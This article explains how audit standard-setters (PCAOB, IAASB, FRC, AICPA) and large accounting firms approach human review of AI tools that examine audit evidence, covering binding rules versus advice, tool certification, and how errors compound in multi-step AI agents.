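# How Audit Standard-Setters and Firms Keep Human Checking Meaningful When AI Reviews the Evidence

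## What an audit is and where AI enters it

In an audit of company accounts, accountants independent of the company examine the financial statements that its management has prepared. They then sign a short report, the core of which is their opinion on whether the statements, taken as a whole, present the company's results and position fairly under the applicable accounting rules. The auditors are responsible for this opinion but not for the accounts, which remain management's responsibility. Shareholders and lenders rely on the opinion because they cannot go through the books themselves.

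Auditors have used computers for decades, but the software now reaches much further. It can test every transaction in a ledger where a person used to test a few dozen, and AI reads contracts, invoices and board minutes that junior staff used to read. Five bodies matter for how people check that work:

- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the US Congress established, oversees the audits of US public companies and of registered brokers and dealers.
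- The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, appoints the PCAOB's board and must approve its rules before they take effect.
- The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international auditing standards that most countries outside the United States adopt or adapt.
- The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets the UK's version of those standards and inspects the audits of listed companies and other large British entities.
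- The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, writes the standards for audits outside the PCAOB's reach, mostly those of private companies.

### What the opinion promises

The auditor promises reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement. The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, its standard on the auditor's general duties, defines reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". A misstatement, whether from error or fraud, is material if it is large or important enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. Accounts with smaller misstatements can still receive a clean opinion. The auditor also accepts a low level of audit risk, which is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated.

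An audit starts with risk assessment. The auditor learns how the business runs and where its accounts could be materially misstated, then responds to each risk with two kinds of procedure. A test of controls checks whether the company's own safeguards against error worked, such as whether the billing system blocked invoices for goods that had not left the warehouse. A substantive procedure looks for misstatements directly. It may examine individual items (a test of details) or compare an amount with an expectation (a substantive analytical procedure), as when an auditor predicts a landlord's income from the number of flats and the average rent. Good controls reduce the substantive work but never remove it. For a significant risk, the PCAOB also requires tests of details. Finally, the auditor evaluates the results, asks the company to correct any misstatements, and signs the audit report.

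Textbooks often express audit risk as the risk of material misstatement multiplied by detection risk, the chance that the auditor's procedures miss the misstatement. Suppose the auditor puts the chance that revenue is materially wrong at 40% before any substantive work, and will accept a 5% chance that it is wrong and the audit misses it. The procedures may then miss such a misstatement at most 12.5% of the time (0.05 ÷ 0.40). Firms more often grade these risks as higher or lower instead of using percentages, but the reasoning is the same.

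The auditor also tests against a figure called tolerable misstatement, which is the most misstatement they will accept in one tested population, such as the year's sales. The auditor sets it at or below performance materiality, which is lower than materiality for the financial statements as a whole, because modest errors in several accounts can add up to a material one.

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information, from audit procedures or elsewhere, that the auditor uses in reaching the conclusions behind the opinion. It includes information that contradicts management's claims as well as information that supports them. When the company produced the information, such as a ledger, the auditor must test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. Under the standard, auditors judge evidence by its quantity and its quality, meaning its relevance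 and reliability, and more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. Auditors must also exercise professional skepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. The PCAOB says this includes assuming neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and considering the auditor's own possible bias as well as management's.

### One sale through the audit

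Suppose a manufacturer whose financial year ends on 31 December sells 200 pumps for $90,000 in the last week of the year. The customer sends a purchase order. A carrier takes the pumps and issues a delivery note. The manufacturer sends an invoice and enters the sale in its ledger, and the customer's payment reaches its bank in February. *Revenue and Collection Cycle*, a university auditing lecture, divides sales into the same four stages (order, delivery, billing, collection) and lists what could go wrong at each, such as a fictitious sale at the order stage.

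| What the auditor compares | What the auditor wants to know |
|---|---|
| Ledger entry and invoice | Did the company record the right amount? |
| Invoice and delivery note | Did 200 pumps leave, and did they leave before the year ended? |
| Invoice and purchase order | Did a customer ask for these goods at this price? |
| Invoice and February bank receipt | Did the customer accept the debt and pay it? |

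Each comparison tests an assertion, a claim that management makes implicitly by publishing the accounts, such as that the sale occurred or that its amount is right. The direction of the test matters too. An auditor who starts from the ledger can find a sale that never happened, but not one that the company failed to record. To test whether the ledger is complete, the auditor has to start from the delivery notes and look for each one in the ledger.

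The papers are not equally good evidence. The manufacturer produced the invoice, while the order, the delivery note and the receipt came from outsiders. But the outsiders' documents usually reach the auditor through the manufacturer, which could have altered them. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) gives cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders as its examples of external information that reaches the auditor this way. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must respond to signs that a document is not genuine.

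Auditors generally get better evidence of what a customer owes by asking the customer. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* tells them to confirm the debt directly with the customer or to look directly at records that a knowledgeable outsider keeps. If experience shows that neither is feasible, they can use later cash receipts, shipping documents, orders and signed contracts instead.

Suppose the sales director has kept a side letter out of the file that allows the customer to return all the pumps in March for a full refund. Matching the order, delivery note, invoice and receipt would not reveal the letter, because they still agree to the dollar, yet some or all of the $90,000 may not count as revenue for the year. Partly because of cases like this, the PCAOB has auditors presume a fraud risk in how a company recognises revenue, and it suggests asking customers to confirm that no side agreement exists.

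### Who checks whom

A junior staff member usually makes these comparisons. A manager then reviews the work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the reviewer must evaluate whether the staff member performed and documented the work, whether it met its objective, and whether the results support the conclusion. The engagement partner, who is senior to the manager, has primary responsibility for the audit and keeps it even when others help with the review. The partner must personally review enough of the file to determine that the significant judgements were appropriate and that sufficient evidence supports the opinion.

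The engagement quality reviewer comes from outside the team. The reviewer must be a partner, someone of equivalent standing or a qualified person from another firm, and cannot have led either of the two previous audits of the same company. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, the reviewer talks to the team, reads documentation on the significant judgements and decides whether to approve the report. The firm may not let the client use the report until the reviewer approves it. Under the AICPA's own standard, the reviewer does not assess whether the whole engagement complied with professional standards.

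The outside inspector comes last and examines selected audits. In the United States, this is the PCAOB. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August 2026 that results had improved at the six largest firms. The SEC has removed four of the PCAOB's five board members and appointed Demetrios "Jim" Logothetis as chair, according to *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, by the law firm Parker Poe. *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to use the firms' own internal assessments to find risky clients, which could mean inspecting more audits.

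More senior reviewers see less of the raw evidence. As a rule, only the staff member compares the delivery note with the invoice, while the manager, partner and quality reviewer mostly see a record of the comparison. When software does the comparison, even the staff member is reviewing an output, and everyone above is reviewing the record of that review. If the software wrongly clears a sale, the more senior reviewers have little reason to check the documents.

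Firms have so far responded to this by keeping responsibility with the people who already held it. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) reports that some firms said team members who use generative AI remain responsible for the results, and supervisors must review such work as diligently as any other. At that time the firms used generative AI mainly for administration and research, and some barred it from audit procedures. The rule makes clear who is accountable, but it is harder to say how a supervisor can diligently review 200,000 comparisons that no person made. The answer depends a good deal on the tool.

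### Four kinds of tool

The PCAOB uses the term "technology-assisted analysis" for analysing electronic information with technology-based tools during an audit. In 2026, the IAASB proposed replacing its phrase "automated tools and techniques" with "technological tools". Both terms cover tools that need very different checking.

Fixed-rule matching is the simplest. A program compares the invoice with the delivery note for every sale of the year and lists the sales where the dates or quantities differ. This is a full-population test, a procedure that software applies to every item instead of to a sample. The listed sales are flagged items, which somebody must follow up, and the rest are passed items. Because the program treats identical inputs identically, a person can check the rule once, check the data that went in, and then investigate the flagged items. It is harder to judge whether the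 rule tests what the auditor needs to know. In *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), the PCAOB notes that an auditor who matches invoiced with shipped quantities across a whole population may still need to examine a sample of purchase orders and cash receipts.

In machine-learning anomaly scoring, a model learns patterns from data instead of following a rule someone wrote. It scores each transaction by how far it departs from those patterns and flags those above a threshold. The person has to check what the model learned as normal, where the threshold is, and why each flagged item scored high. Many unusual entries are correct, such as a large insurance payout after a fire, while a false sale made to look like the others will score low. If the company has booked false sales all year, the model may well have learned them as normal.

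Errors in a language model's output are harder to spot because the text reads well. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists five defects to look for: fabricated information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. When a summary cites its sources, a reviewer can check each statement against them and catch a fabrication or distortion fairly quickly. An omission has no citation to check, so the reviewer has to know what the source contains. This is presumably why the imaginary firm in the FRC's worked example of a tool that summarises board minutes still requires the auditor to read the minutes.

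The same guidance describes a contract tool that auditors check much less closely. The tool picks out contracts with a higher risk of misstated revenue, which the auditor then tests in detail. The auditor considers only whether the tool's overall result fits what the team knows of the company, and intervenes when the tool prompts for it. Nobody reviews the classification of each contract. The firm therefore relies heavily on certification, its central approval of a tool for a stated use on audits, and on the testing behind that approval.

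AI agents carry out several steps towards a goal, with some freedom over how they do so. An agent told to test December's sales might fetch the documents, choose the comparisons, search for a missing delivery note and draft a conclusion. A small error in an early step can grow in the later ones. The FRC also warns that an agent's goal may drift as the system repeatedly compresses its instructions to fit the limited text a model can take in at once. A reviewer who sees only the final draft may miss these problems because the draft can still be coherent. The reviewer therefore has to check the plan and the intermediate results, at points where the agent stops and waits. The FRC calls this person a "human in the loop", someone who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it runs.

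Real products combine these kinds. In the FRC's contract example, a language model extracts and evaluates clauses, a calculator turns the findings into a risk score, and a workflow engine moves the job through steps that people designed. A reviewer of such a tool needs to know which part produced a given result.

### More examined, the same hours

Testing a sample carries sampling risk, which is the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than testing the whole population would. A full-population test removes this risk, but only for the comparison the software makes. It doesn't remove non-sampling risk, which is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as an unsuitable test or a reviewer who misses a visible error. For example, the pumps with the side letter would pass a matching test of every sale in the ledger.

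Reviewing flagged items also takes time. The PCAOB observes that an analysis of a whole population may return "dozens or even hundreds" of items. In a hypothetical company with 200,000 sales a year, a rule that flags one in 200 would produce 1,000 items. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours, compared with 30 hours for a traditional sample of 60 sales at half an hour each. The mismatch is real, since software can examine another 100,000 sales at almost no cost while the audit's deadline and budget stay roughly the same.

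The FRC also cautions that AI-enabled procedures can cover entire populations yet be less conclusive about each item than traditional substantive work, and it sees no sure way to compare the two numerically. A person who opened 60 sets of documents might have noticed something odd that the test wasn't looking for, which a matching rule cannot do. Under time pressure, auditors may also accept a machine's output without enough checking. This tendency, called automation bias, is hardest to resist when the previous 400 flags were all harmless.

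Hood (*PCAOB's Logothetis*, September 2026) reported that Logothetis of the PCAOB expects AI to strengthen accounting but holds that it can do only part of an auditor's job. People have limited hours for the rest, so somebody must decide which flagged items, passed items and source documents a person will open.

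## Which rules bind the auditor and which only advise

No auditing standard specifies how many items a person must check when AI reviews the evidence. The binding rules set out what the auditor must achieve, and most of what regulators and professional bodies have added since 2024 is advice on how to achieve it with software. The PCAOB can fine an auditor who breaks one of its standards, or bar them from public company audits. An auditor who ignores advice, such as a practice aid, breaks no rule but may struggle to explain the choice to an inspector.

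Few of the binding rules mention AI. *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*, an overview from the California Society of CPAs (CalCPA), describes AI tools as widely used in audits but still governed largely by older standards. Under PCAOB rules, the same supervision standard, AS 1201, applies whether a manager is reviewing a contract summary written by an AI or by a trainee.

| Rule or guide | Force | Date |
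|---|---|---|
| PCAOB amendments on technology-assisted analysis | Binding on audits under PCAOB standards | Financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
| PCAOB's QC 1000, on quality control | Binding on audit firms | 15 December 2026 |
| IAASB drafts of three revised standards | None until final and adopted nationally | About April 2029 at the earliest |
| IAASB Technology Position | Guides the IAASB's own work | 2024 |
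| PCAOB policy statement and staff examples on paragraph .10A | Advice on reading a binding rule | September and October 2025 |
| AICPA questions and answers on technology | Advice | October 2025 |
| FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI | Advice | 2026 |
| AICPA practice aid on AI | Advice | October 2026 |
| PCAOB staff guidance on "super intelligence" | Advice, still in preparation | No date |

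### The PCAOB's 2024 amendments

The amendments change two standards that the PCAOB issued in 2010: AS 1105, on evidence, and AS 2301, on how the auditor responds to the risks of misstatement. Auditors now use technology-assisted analysis much more than they did then. The PCAOB wanted to reduce the risk that an auditor would perform such an analysis and then issue an opinion without enough evidence. Its research on data and technology informed the amendments.

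The board adopted the amendments unanimously on 12 June 2024, and the SEC approved them on 20 August. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024), the amendments clarify what counts as a test of details and require an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes to achieve each of them. Suppose an auditor analyses all 200,000 of a company's sales to see which customers look risky. The same analysis can also serve as a substantive procedure, but only if it goes beyond listing risky customers and gives evidence that the sales happened and that the company recorded them correctly.

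The amendments also stress controls over information technology and the level of detail in the data, since monthly totals would not reveal an individual false sale. Other paragraphs cover the items a test flags and the reliability of outside documents that the company provides to the auditor. The wording of "technology-assisted analysis" would cover an AI model that scores ledger entries as well as a spreadsheet that adds them up.

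For a company with a calendar financial year, the amendments first apply to the 2026 accounts, and the auditor will sign the opinion on those in early 2027. As of early December 2026, no full financial year under the amendments has ended, so inspectors have no finished full-year audit to judge by the new wording, and it is not yet clear how strictly they will read it. The SEC expected the amendments' direct costs and benefits to be fairly modest.

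The other binding change is QC 1000, which requires each firm to design its quality control around the risks of its own practice. That quality control system covers the technology the firm gives its auditors.

### What the PCAOB plans and what its leaders have said

The PCAOB has no project to write a standard on AI. Its new leadership asked the public about strategic priorities in March 2026 and issued an interim agenda on 5 May. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026), the research on technology was the only project kept from the previous board's agenda. Two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that dozens of comment letters had listed AI and private equity's growing stake in accounting firms as the top threats.

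In June the PCAOB consulted specifically on standard setting, and on 30 September it published updated agendas. *PCAOB updates agendas to reflect board priorities and stakeholder input* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board had never before sought public comment to shape its agendas. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists five standard-setting projects: auditors' letters to underwriters, auditor independence, fraud, companies' breaches of law, and going concern (whether a company can stay in business). Technology may come up in the fraud and going concern projects. AI otherwise falls under research, which may lead to a new standard, guidance, or only further research.

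The PCAOB's closest text on AI review is staff guidance, still in preparation, on what it now calls "super intelligence". The guidance is meant to cover both a company's use of the technology in its financial reporting and the auditor's own use. The agenda does not define the term, but the PCAOB seems to use it where other bodies write "AI". Staff guidance explains how to apply existing standards and cannot add requirements to them.

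A binding US rule on AI is therefore probably some years away. The 2024 amendments took effect 18 months after adoption, and a new standard would need research and a public proposal first. The board can be quicker. It adopted changes to QC 1000 on 9 September 2026, the SEC approved them on 2 November, and they take effect on 15 December. But those were narrow revisions to a standard firms were already preparing for.

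Board members have said more in speeches, which give their own views and bind no one. In November 2025 George Botic, then acting chair, told an advisory group that the PCAOB should not "wait and see". In those remarks, which the PCAOB published as *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, he suggested that "human-in-the-lead" may be a better aim than "human-in-the-loop". He also warned that AI could weaken auditors' critical thinking, citing research in which students who used language models reasoned less well than students who used ordinary search. That research is weak evidence about trained auditors, but it is consistent with his later argument. In Accounting Today's *Fireside chat with PCAOB acting chair George Botic*, he describes an "automation paradox" and quotes the writer Margaret Heffernan: "The less we do something, the worse we get at it." If software does the core procedures,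 the people who review its work may lose the skill they need to review it.

NYSSCPA's *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI* (2025) reports that Botic said AI tools can greatly reduce the chance of missing irregularities by improving risk assessment and making it more efficient to test whole populations.

In CFO Brew's *The PCAOB should not be a black box, chair says*, Logothetis, the current chair, is surprised at how little the PCAOB had invested in technology and wants it to at least keep up with the firms it inspects. In June 2026, he said that the gap between how firms perform audits and how the PCAOB oversees them was widening (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). He proposes making a firm's quality control the main subject of inspection and using individual audit files to check how it works in practice. If that happens,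 a firm's rules for reviewing AI output could matter to inspectors as much as the review in any one file.

### The IAASB's longer timetable

In 2024 the IAASB set out its general approach to technology in a Technology Position, and it also has a catalogue of the issues that technology raises for its standards. Both direct the board's own work. These documents and the board's series of guides on technology impose no duties on auditors.

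The August 2026 drafts will bind auditors once they are final and a country has adopted them. The IAASB (2026) proposes to revise ISA 330 on responses to risk, ISA 500 on audit evidence, and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. The drafts contain a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. They put more weight on the purpose of each procedure and repeat the need for skepticism throughout the audit. They also include guidance on when to use technology, but guidance in an international standard explains the requirements and adds none of its own.

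Comments are due by 15 December 2026. The IAASB aims to finish the standards in late 2027 and to leave at least 18 months before they take effect. If it finishes between October and December 2027, the earliest effective date would fall between April and June 2029. International standards usually apply to financial periods that begin on or after the effective date, so the first full-year audit the new standards could bind would cover a year starting around April 2029, with an opinion signed in mid-2030. For a company with a calendar year, the first audit under them would cover 2030, and the auditor would sign the opinion in early 2031. In the UK, the FRC would also have to issue its own version, which could take longer.

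Until then, an auditor using international standards has to apply the existing ones to whatever tools the firm approves.

### The AICPA's practice aid

The AICPA has moved faster by giving advice. In October 2025 it published questions and answers on technology in audits, which RSM's *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology* (2025) describes as nonauthoritative. They cover topics such as whether US standards for private company audits permit automated tools and how to analyse whole populations. A practice aid on AI followed in October 2026. It is no more binding than the questions and answers, but auditors can use it now.

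Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, describes its two parts. The first is about companies that use AI in their financial reporting. It advises auditors to find out early how far the company relies on AI, to distinguish AI from ordinary automation, and to consider risks such as invented output, bias, and results that nobody can explain. The second part is about the auditor's own tools, and it assigns the work of supervision to particular people:

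- The firm sets quality management policies for AI tools and makes sure that teams are competent to use them.
- The team plans what it will use AI for on the particular audit.
- The engagement partner understands the tools, confirms that the firm has approved them and ensures that staff use them correctly.

The auditor stays responsible for supervision, review and the conclusions. A partner can't answer a later challenge by saying that the firm had approved the tool, because approval is only one of the three things the partner is meant to consider. Understanding the tool is the hardest of the three. A partner can quickly check whether a tool is on the firm's list, but even the people who built a language model may not understand why it classified a contract as low risk. In practice, the partner probably has to settle for knowing what the tool is for, where it tends to fail, and what the staff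 did about those weaknesses.

None of the duties Bacudo lists requires a specific amount of review. The AICPA plans to expand the first part with more detail on assessing risk and evaluating evidence when a company uses AI, and to add questions and answers to the second part.

### Principles or specific rules

Standard-setters have deliberately not specified how much review is required. The IAASB concluded that principles, rather than technology-specific rules, are the best way to keep standards relevant as technology changes quickly. The SEC likewise approved the PCAOB's amendments as principles-based and adaptable.

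Audit standards change more slowly than the tools auditors use. The PCAOB issued two standards in 2010 and did not amend them for technology-assisted analysis until 2024. That year its staff found that firms used generative AI mainly for administration and research, but by 2026 the FRC was publishing guidance on agents. If the PCAOB had written a rule in 2024 for that year's tools, it would have come into force only in December 2025 and would probably have barely covered agents. The IAASB faces the same problem with its new standards, which have to make sense in 2030.

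Supporters also argue that specific rules deter useful tools, because a firm that uses a tool the rule doesn't mention risks an inspector's objection. The SEC's order does cite the PCAOB's view that some auditors had been reluctant to use technology-assisted analysis for fear of breaking the standards. But those were the general standards of 2010, so vague wording seems to have deterred these auditors, which is nearly the opposite of what supporters claim.

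In the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, argued for more clarity mainly because firms unsure about the rules may go back to less effective manual methods simply because they know those will pass inspection. Ho asked for guidance on validating models, documentation and quality control, and for inspectors with the training and clear criteria to judge AI procedures fairly. Ho described the return to manual work as a risk and named no firm that had done it.

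The best evidence that principles leave firms unsure comes from the comment letters the SEC received on the 2024 amendments. Five of the six letters asked for clarification or changes to paragraph .10A of AS 1105, which covers outside information that the company passes to the auditor. The five came from KPMG, PwC, EY, RSM and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents public company auditors. They thought the paragraph could be read as requiring auditors, in every case, to test either each piece of information for alteration or the company's controls over it. PwC said it could not support the amendments "without further amendment or contemporaneous interpretive guidance".

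The SEC replied that these concerns might be misplaced, and that auditors could do more where the risk was higher and less where it was lower. The firms and the SEC disagreed considerably about how much work the paragraph required. The SEC approved the wording anyway and encouraged the PCAOB to explain it. The board published its policy statement on 18 September 2025, 13 months after the approval. The PCAOB (2025) added worked examples on 1 October, about 11 weeks before the paragraph took effect.

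KPMG also said the new wording made it hard to tell consistently which procedures count as tests of details. The PCAOB had declined to define the items that such a test examines, calling a definition impractical, and the SEC agreed that auditors should choose the level of detail to suit each audit. Suppose a firm's program checks 200,000 invoices by their totals, and an inspector later thinks it should have checked each line, because one invoice can combine goods delivered in December with goods delivered in January. The firm would receive an inspection finding even though both it and the inspector could defend their choice under the standard.

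There is less evidence that inspectors actually differ. Logothetis said that commenters on the PCAOB's priorities wanted more consistency and transparency in how it evaluates inspection findings, which suggests that firms see a problem. Neither Logothetis nor Ho described two inspectors reaching different conclusions about the same AI procedure. Such cases may not exist yet, since the first audits under the amendments are still unfinished.

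Firms also have an interest in which rules bind them. A rule requiring them to review 60 items would let them stop at 60, whatever they had found. MindBridge, which sells software for technology-assisted auditing, told the PCAOB that more guidance would help firms adopt such auditing with confidence. Even so, the profession has not pressed for a standard on AI. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) recommended continued research on technology but gave priority to other subjects, such as fraud and going concern. Responses to the IAASB's drafts may change this, but respondents tend to write close to the deadline, so the 2024 letters remain the better guide.

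The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ho also wanted principles-based guidance, and the PCAOB settled the trouble over paragraph .10A by adding explanations and examples without changing the wording. A rule that fixed the number of items to review would be a poor one, because a matching program's output needs much less checking than an AI agent's. The main weakness of the present arrangement is delay. Firms had to plan for a binding paragraph for a year before the PCAOB explained it, and they are now using AI on audits while the PCAOB has set no date for its AI guidance.

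A rule can also be specific without naming a technology. The PCAOB could require auditors to record how many of the items the software passed were examined by a person, how they chose them, and why they thought that was enough. The requirement would work for both a matching program and an AI agent, and it would give the firm and the inspector the same figures to work from if they disagreed.

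## What the large firms automate and how they approve a tool

Large firms do much of the checking of an AI tool before any audit team uses it. Specialists test the tools, and the firm decides centrally which ones its auditors may use and for what. A partner who uses an approved tool relies on that testing. If the testing was poor, the audit team has more errors to catch and usually doesn't know it.

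### From drafting memos to testing transactions

In mid-2024, auditors made little use of generative AI on audit evidence. PCAOB staff spoke mainly to larger firms, including the US members of the global networks, and reported in July that auditors at some firms could use it to write first drafts of memos and presentations or to search the firm's own accounting and auditing guidance. The firms that barred it from audit procedures were worried about data privacy and unreliable output. Most saw possible later uses, such as summarising legal documents, helping with risk assessment, and comparing amounts in the financial statements with the audited amounts.

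Some of those uses arrived within about a year. In the second half of 2025, the IAASB held eight roundtables with 243 participants, including auditors, regulators, investors and software vendors. Its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) lists firms' uses of AI, including detecting anomalies, testing transactions in detail and checking figures in the financial statements. International networks, national firms and individual audit teams were developing tools.

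Participants expected agents eventually to run audits from start to finish under human oversight, and they regarded a human in the loop as non-negotiable. This agreement is broad but vague, because "in the loop" would describe both someone who approves an agent's final draft and someone who opens every document behind it.

The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), whose members come from 56 jurisdictions, published a report on technology in audits on 20 April 2026, according to RAB-ASR's *IFIAR Report «2026 Use of Technology in audits»* (2026), a notice from the Swiss audit regulator. The South African Accounting Academy's *IFIAR* (2026) summarises it. The regulators think AI and data analytics can make audits more consistent and help auditors find unusual transactions, but they worry that auditors will rely on outputs without challenging them enough. They want each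 firm to have a defined governance system for these risks. IFIAR (2026) cautions that its observations rest on information shared with it and aren't a comprehensive assessment, so they are better evidence of what firms are trying than of whether audits have improved.

### What the four largest firms have put into use

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit most large listed companies. In 2026 several announced AI agents for audit work, but a firm can launch a platform long before relying on it for an audit opinion.

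EY has given the most figures. The Paypers' *EY launches agentic AI in audit across global and MENA markets* reports that, after extended testing and piloting, the firm has deployed AI agents across a practice with 160,000 audit engagements. The agents work inside EY Canvas, a platform that 130,000 staff use and that processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries (the records that post amounts to a company's ledger) each year. That averages nearly 9 million lines per engagement, so people can look at only a tiny share.

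The 160,000 figure is probably the number of audits the platform serves, which is much larger than the number in which an agent has produced evidence. EY expects the technology to support every audit activity from start to finish by 2028, so some activities presumably still lack it.

KPMG's most informative step is a trial. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reported in November that the firm had completed its first AI-driven audit of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London. KPMG ran it alongside a conventional audit so it could compare the results. The comparison is limited because it covers one company. If that company's accounts were clean, two audits that found nothing wrong would provide little evidence about whether the agents can find a misstatement.

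The same week, KPMG's US firm introduced an audit platform that *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US* (Umesh, 2026) describes as AI-native. Deloitte had added a network of agents to Omnia, its global audit platform, in June (Umesh, 2026, *Deloitte adds unified ‘agentic’ AI layer to Omnia audit platform*). Neither launch shows how much audit evidence the agents now produce. PwC has for years used its Halo software to search a company's journal entries for unusual ones, an older kind of full-population test.

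The firms have been more general about what a person must still check. Of the firms the PCAOB interviewed in 2024, those investing in generative AI said people would need to review its output. ACCA, a global accountancy body, says in *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* that the human auditor always stays accountable. Neither statement specifies which documents an auditor should open. The FRC's worked examples of the board-minutes tool and the contract tool are more specific, but they describe an imaginary firm.

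### The firm's duty to manage its tools

The international standard ISQM 1 has applied to firms' quality management since December 2022. It requires a firm to set objectives for the quality of its work, identify what could stop it from meeting them, and design responses. One objective is to obtain or develop suitable technology, maintain it and use it properly. ISA 220 (Revised) covers the engagement partner's responsibility for quality on a particular audit.

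The UK version of ISQM 1 requires a firm's system to give reasonable assurance that its audits meet professional standards, and the FRC observes that firms often certify their tools for that reason. ISQM 1 doesn't prescribe a certification process, so firms have a lot of freedom to decide how strict certification is.

The PCAOB's QC 1000, which takes effect a year later than first planned, imposes a similar duty on firms that audit US public companies. Large firms will probably try to satisfy both standards with one approval process, since they use the same software on both kinds of audit.

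At the roundtables, participants thought the international standards were sound but wanted help applying them to tools that are opaque, change over time, or can give different answers to the same question. The IAASB chose to write guidance, which it can publish and update faster than a standard. The first guide came out on 11 November 2026 and adds no requirements. According to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, the guide explains what an AI-enabled tool is, describes the tool's life cycle, sets out the responsibilities of the firm and the audit team, and helps firms identify risks to quality.

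The IAASB plans to publish its more practical guides in 2027. The first, due in January or February, covers the firm's work before it deploys a tool. The second, due in April or May, covers how audit teams use and oversee the tool, and the third, due in July or August, covers monitoring after deployment.

The expert group that advises on the guides has members from the four largest firms, the audit software companies Inflo and Caseware, the PCAOB and the FRC, according to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream*. Their involvement should keep the advice workable, but it also means the firms are helping to shape the guidance that regulators may later have in mind when they judge a firm's approval process.

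### Three ways a tool can damage an audit

The FRC distinguishes three risks in its March 2026 guidance, which it wrote for the central teams that develop AI tools and the methods for using them.

Output is deficient when the tool gets something wrong. The cause may be the language model, another component of the tool, the auditor's instructions or the documents the tool draws on. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to evaluate a company's controls one by one and then combine the results, but doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The overall rating may therefore be too favourable even if each individual rating is right.

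An auditor can misuse a tool's output even when the tool has worked perfectly. Suppose the tool searches contracts for leases and summarises the relevant clauses. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts may not look for other obligations in them, such as cleaning up a site, which the company should have provided for in its accounts.

In the third case, non-compliant methodology, the tool and the auditor both do what the firm intended, but the firm's method doesn't meet auditing standards. For example, a firm might overestimate how well a tool finds risky contracts and let its teams do too little other work on revenue. This is the hardest of the three cases for a team to notice, because the team has followed its instructions. The flaw also affects every audit that uses the method.

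The FRC groups the remedies into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. A firm can do more of one and less of another. For example, lighter review may be reasonable if a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. The review may need to be heavier if auditors write their own prompts, because central tests are then less informative.

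The FRC accepts a tool with a higher risk of deficient output if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a material misstatement. Suppose the old procedure detects a misstatement 70% of the time, while the new one detects it 95% of the time when the tool's output is sound and never when the output is deficient. If the output is sound 90% of the time, the new procedure detects the misstatement about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90), up from 70%.

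I̶n practice, a firm rarely knows these percentages.

It has to estimate them from its tests, and the estimate for the old procedure is often a guess too, because few firms have measured how many errors their manual work misses.

### How a small error grows inside an agent

An agent passes work between components, and the FRC describes three ways this can go wrong even when each component looks acceptable. A later step can magnify a small early error, information can lose its meaning as it passes through several steps, and two components can interpret the same thing differently.

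Suppose an agent has to check whether the goods in a manufacturer's 1,000 December sales left the warehouse before the year ended:

1. A language model plans the work and asks a document reader for the date on each delivery note.
2. The reader returns the date at the top, when the warehouse printed the note. The date that matters is lower down, where the carrier signed for the goods.
3. A matching program compares the printed dates with 31 December. It passes 985 sales and lists 15 whose notes are illegible.
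4. A language model summarises the result as "no late deliveries found, some notes unclear".
5. The agent drafts its conclusion: the December sales left the warehouse before the year end.

A shipment of pumps passes this test when its note was printed on 30 December and the carrier collected the pumps on 2 January. The matching program worked correctly, but the reader and the planner used "date" for different things, which affected every sale. The 15 illegible notes were lost separately, over two rounds of summary. A manager who reads only the conclusion has no reason to doubt it, but someone who opens a few delivery notes after step 2 would probably see both dates within minutes.

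Unrelated errors also add up. If each step is right 98% of the time and no later step corrects a mistake, a five-step task comes out right about 90% of the time and a 20-step task about 67%. Real agents can be more accurate because some components catch others' mistakes, but they can also be less accurate over a whole audit, where one misreading may recur in thousands of documents.

The FRC suggests removing unnecessary steps, standardising the format in which components exchange information, and keeping a record of the goal and the main intermediate results. It also suggests having a second language model, preferably a different one, criticise the work of the first. The second model needs the original documents, because it will find nothing wrong with the extracted dates if it receives only those.

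### Approving a tool, step by step

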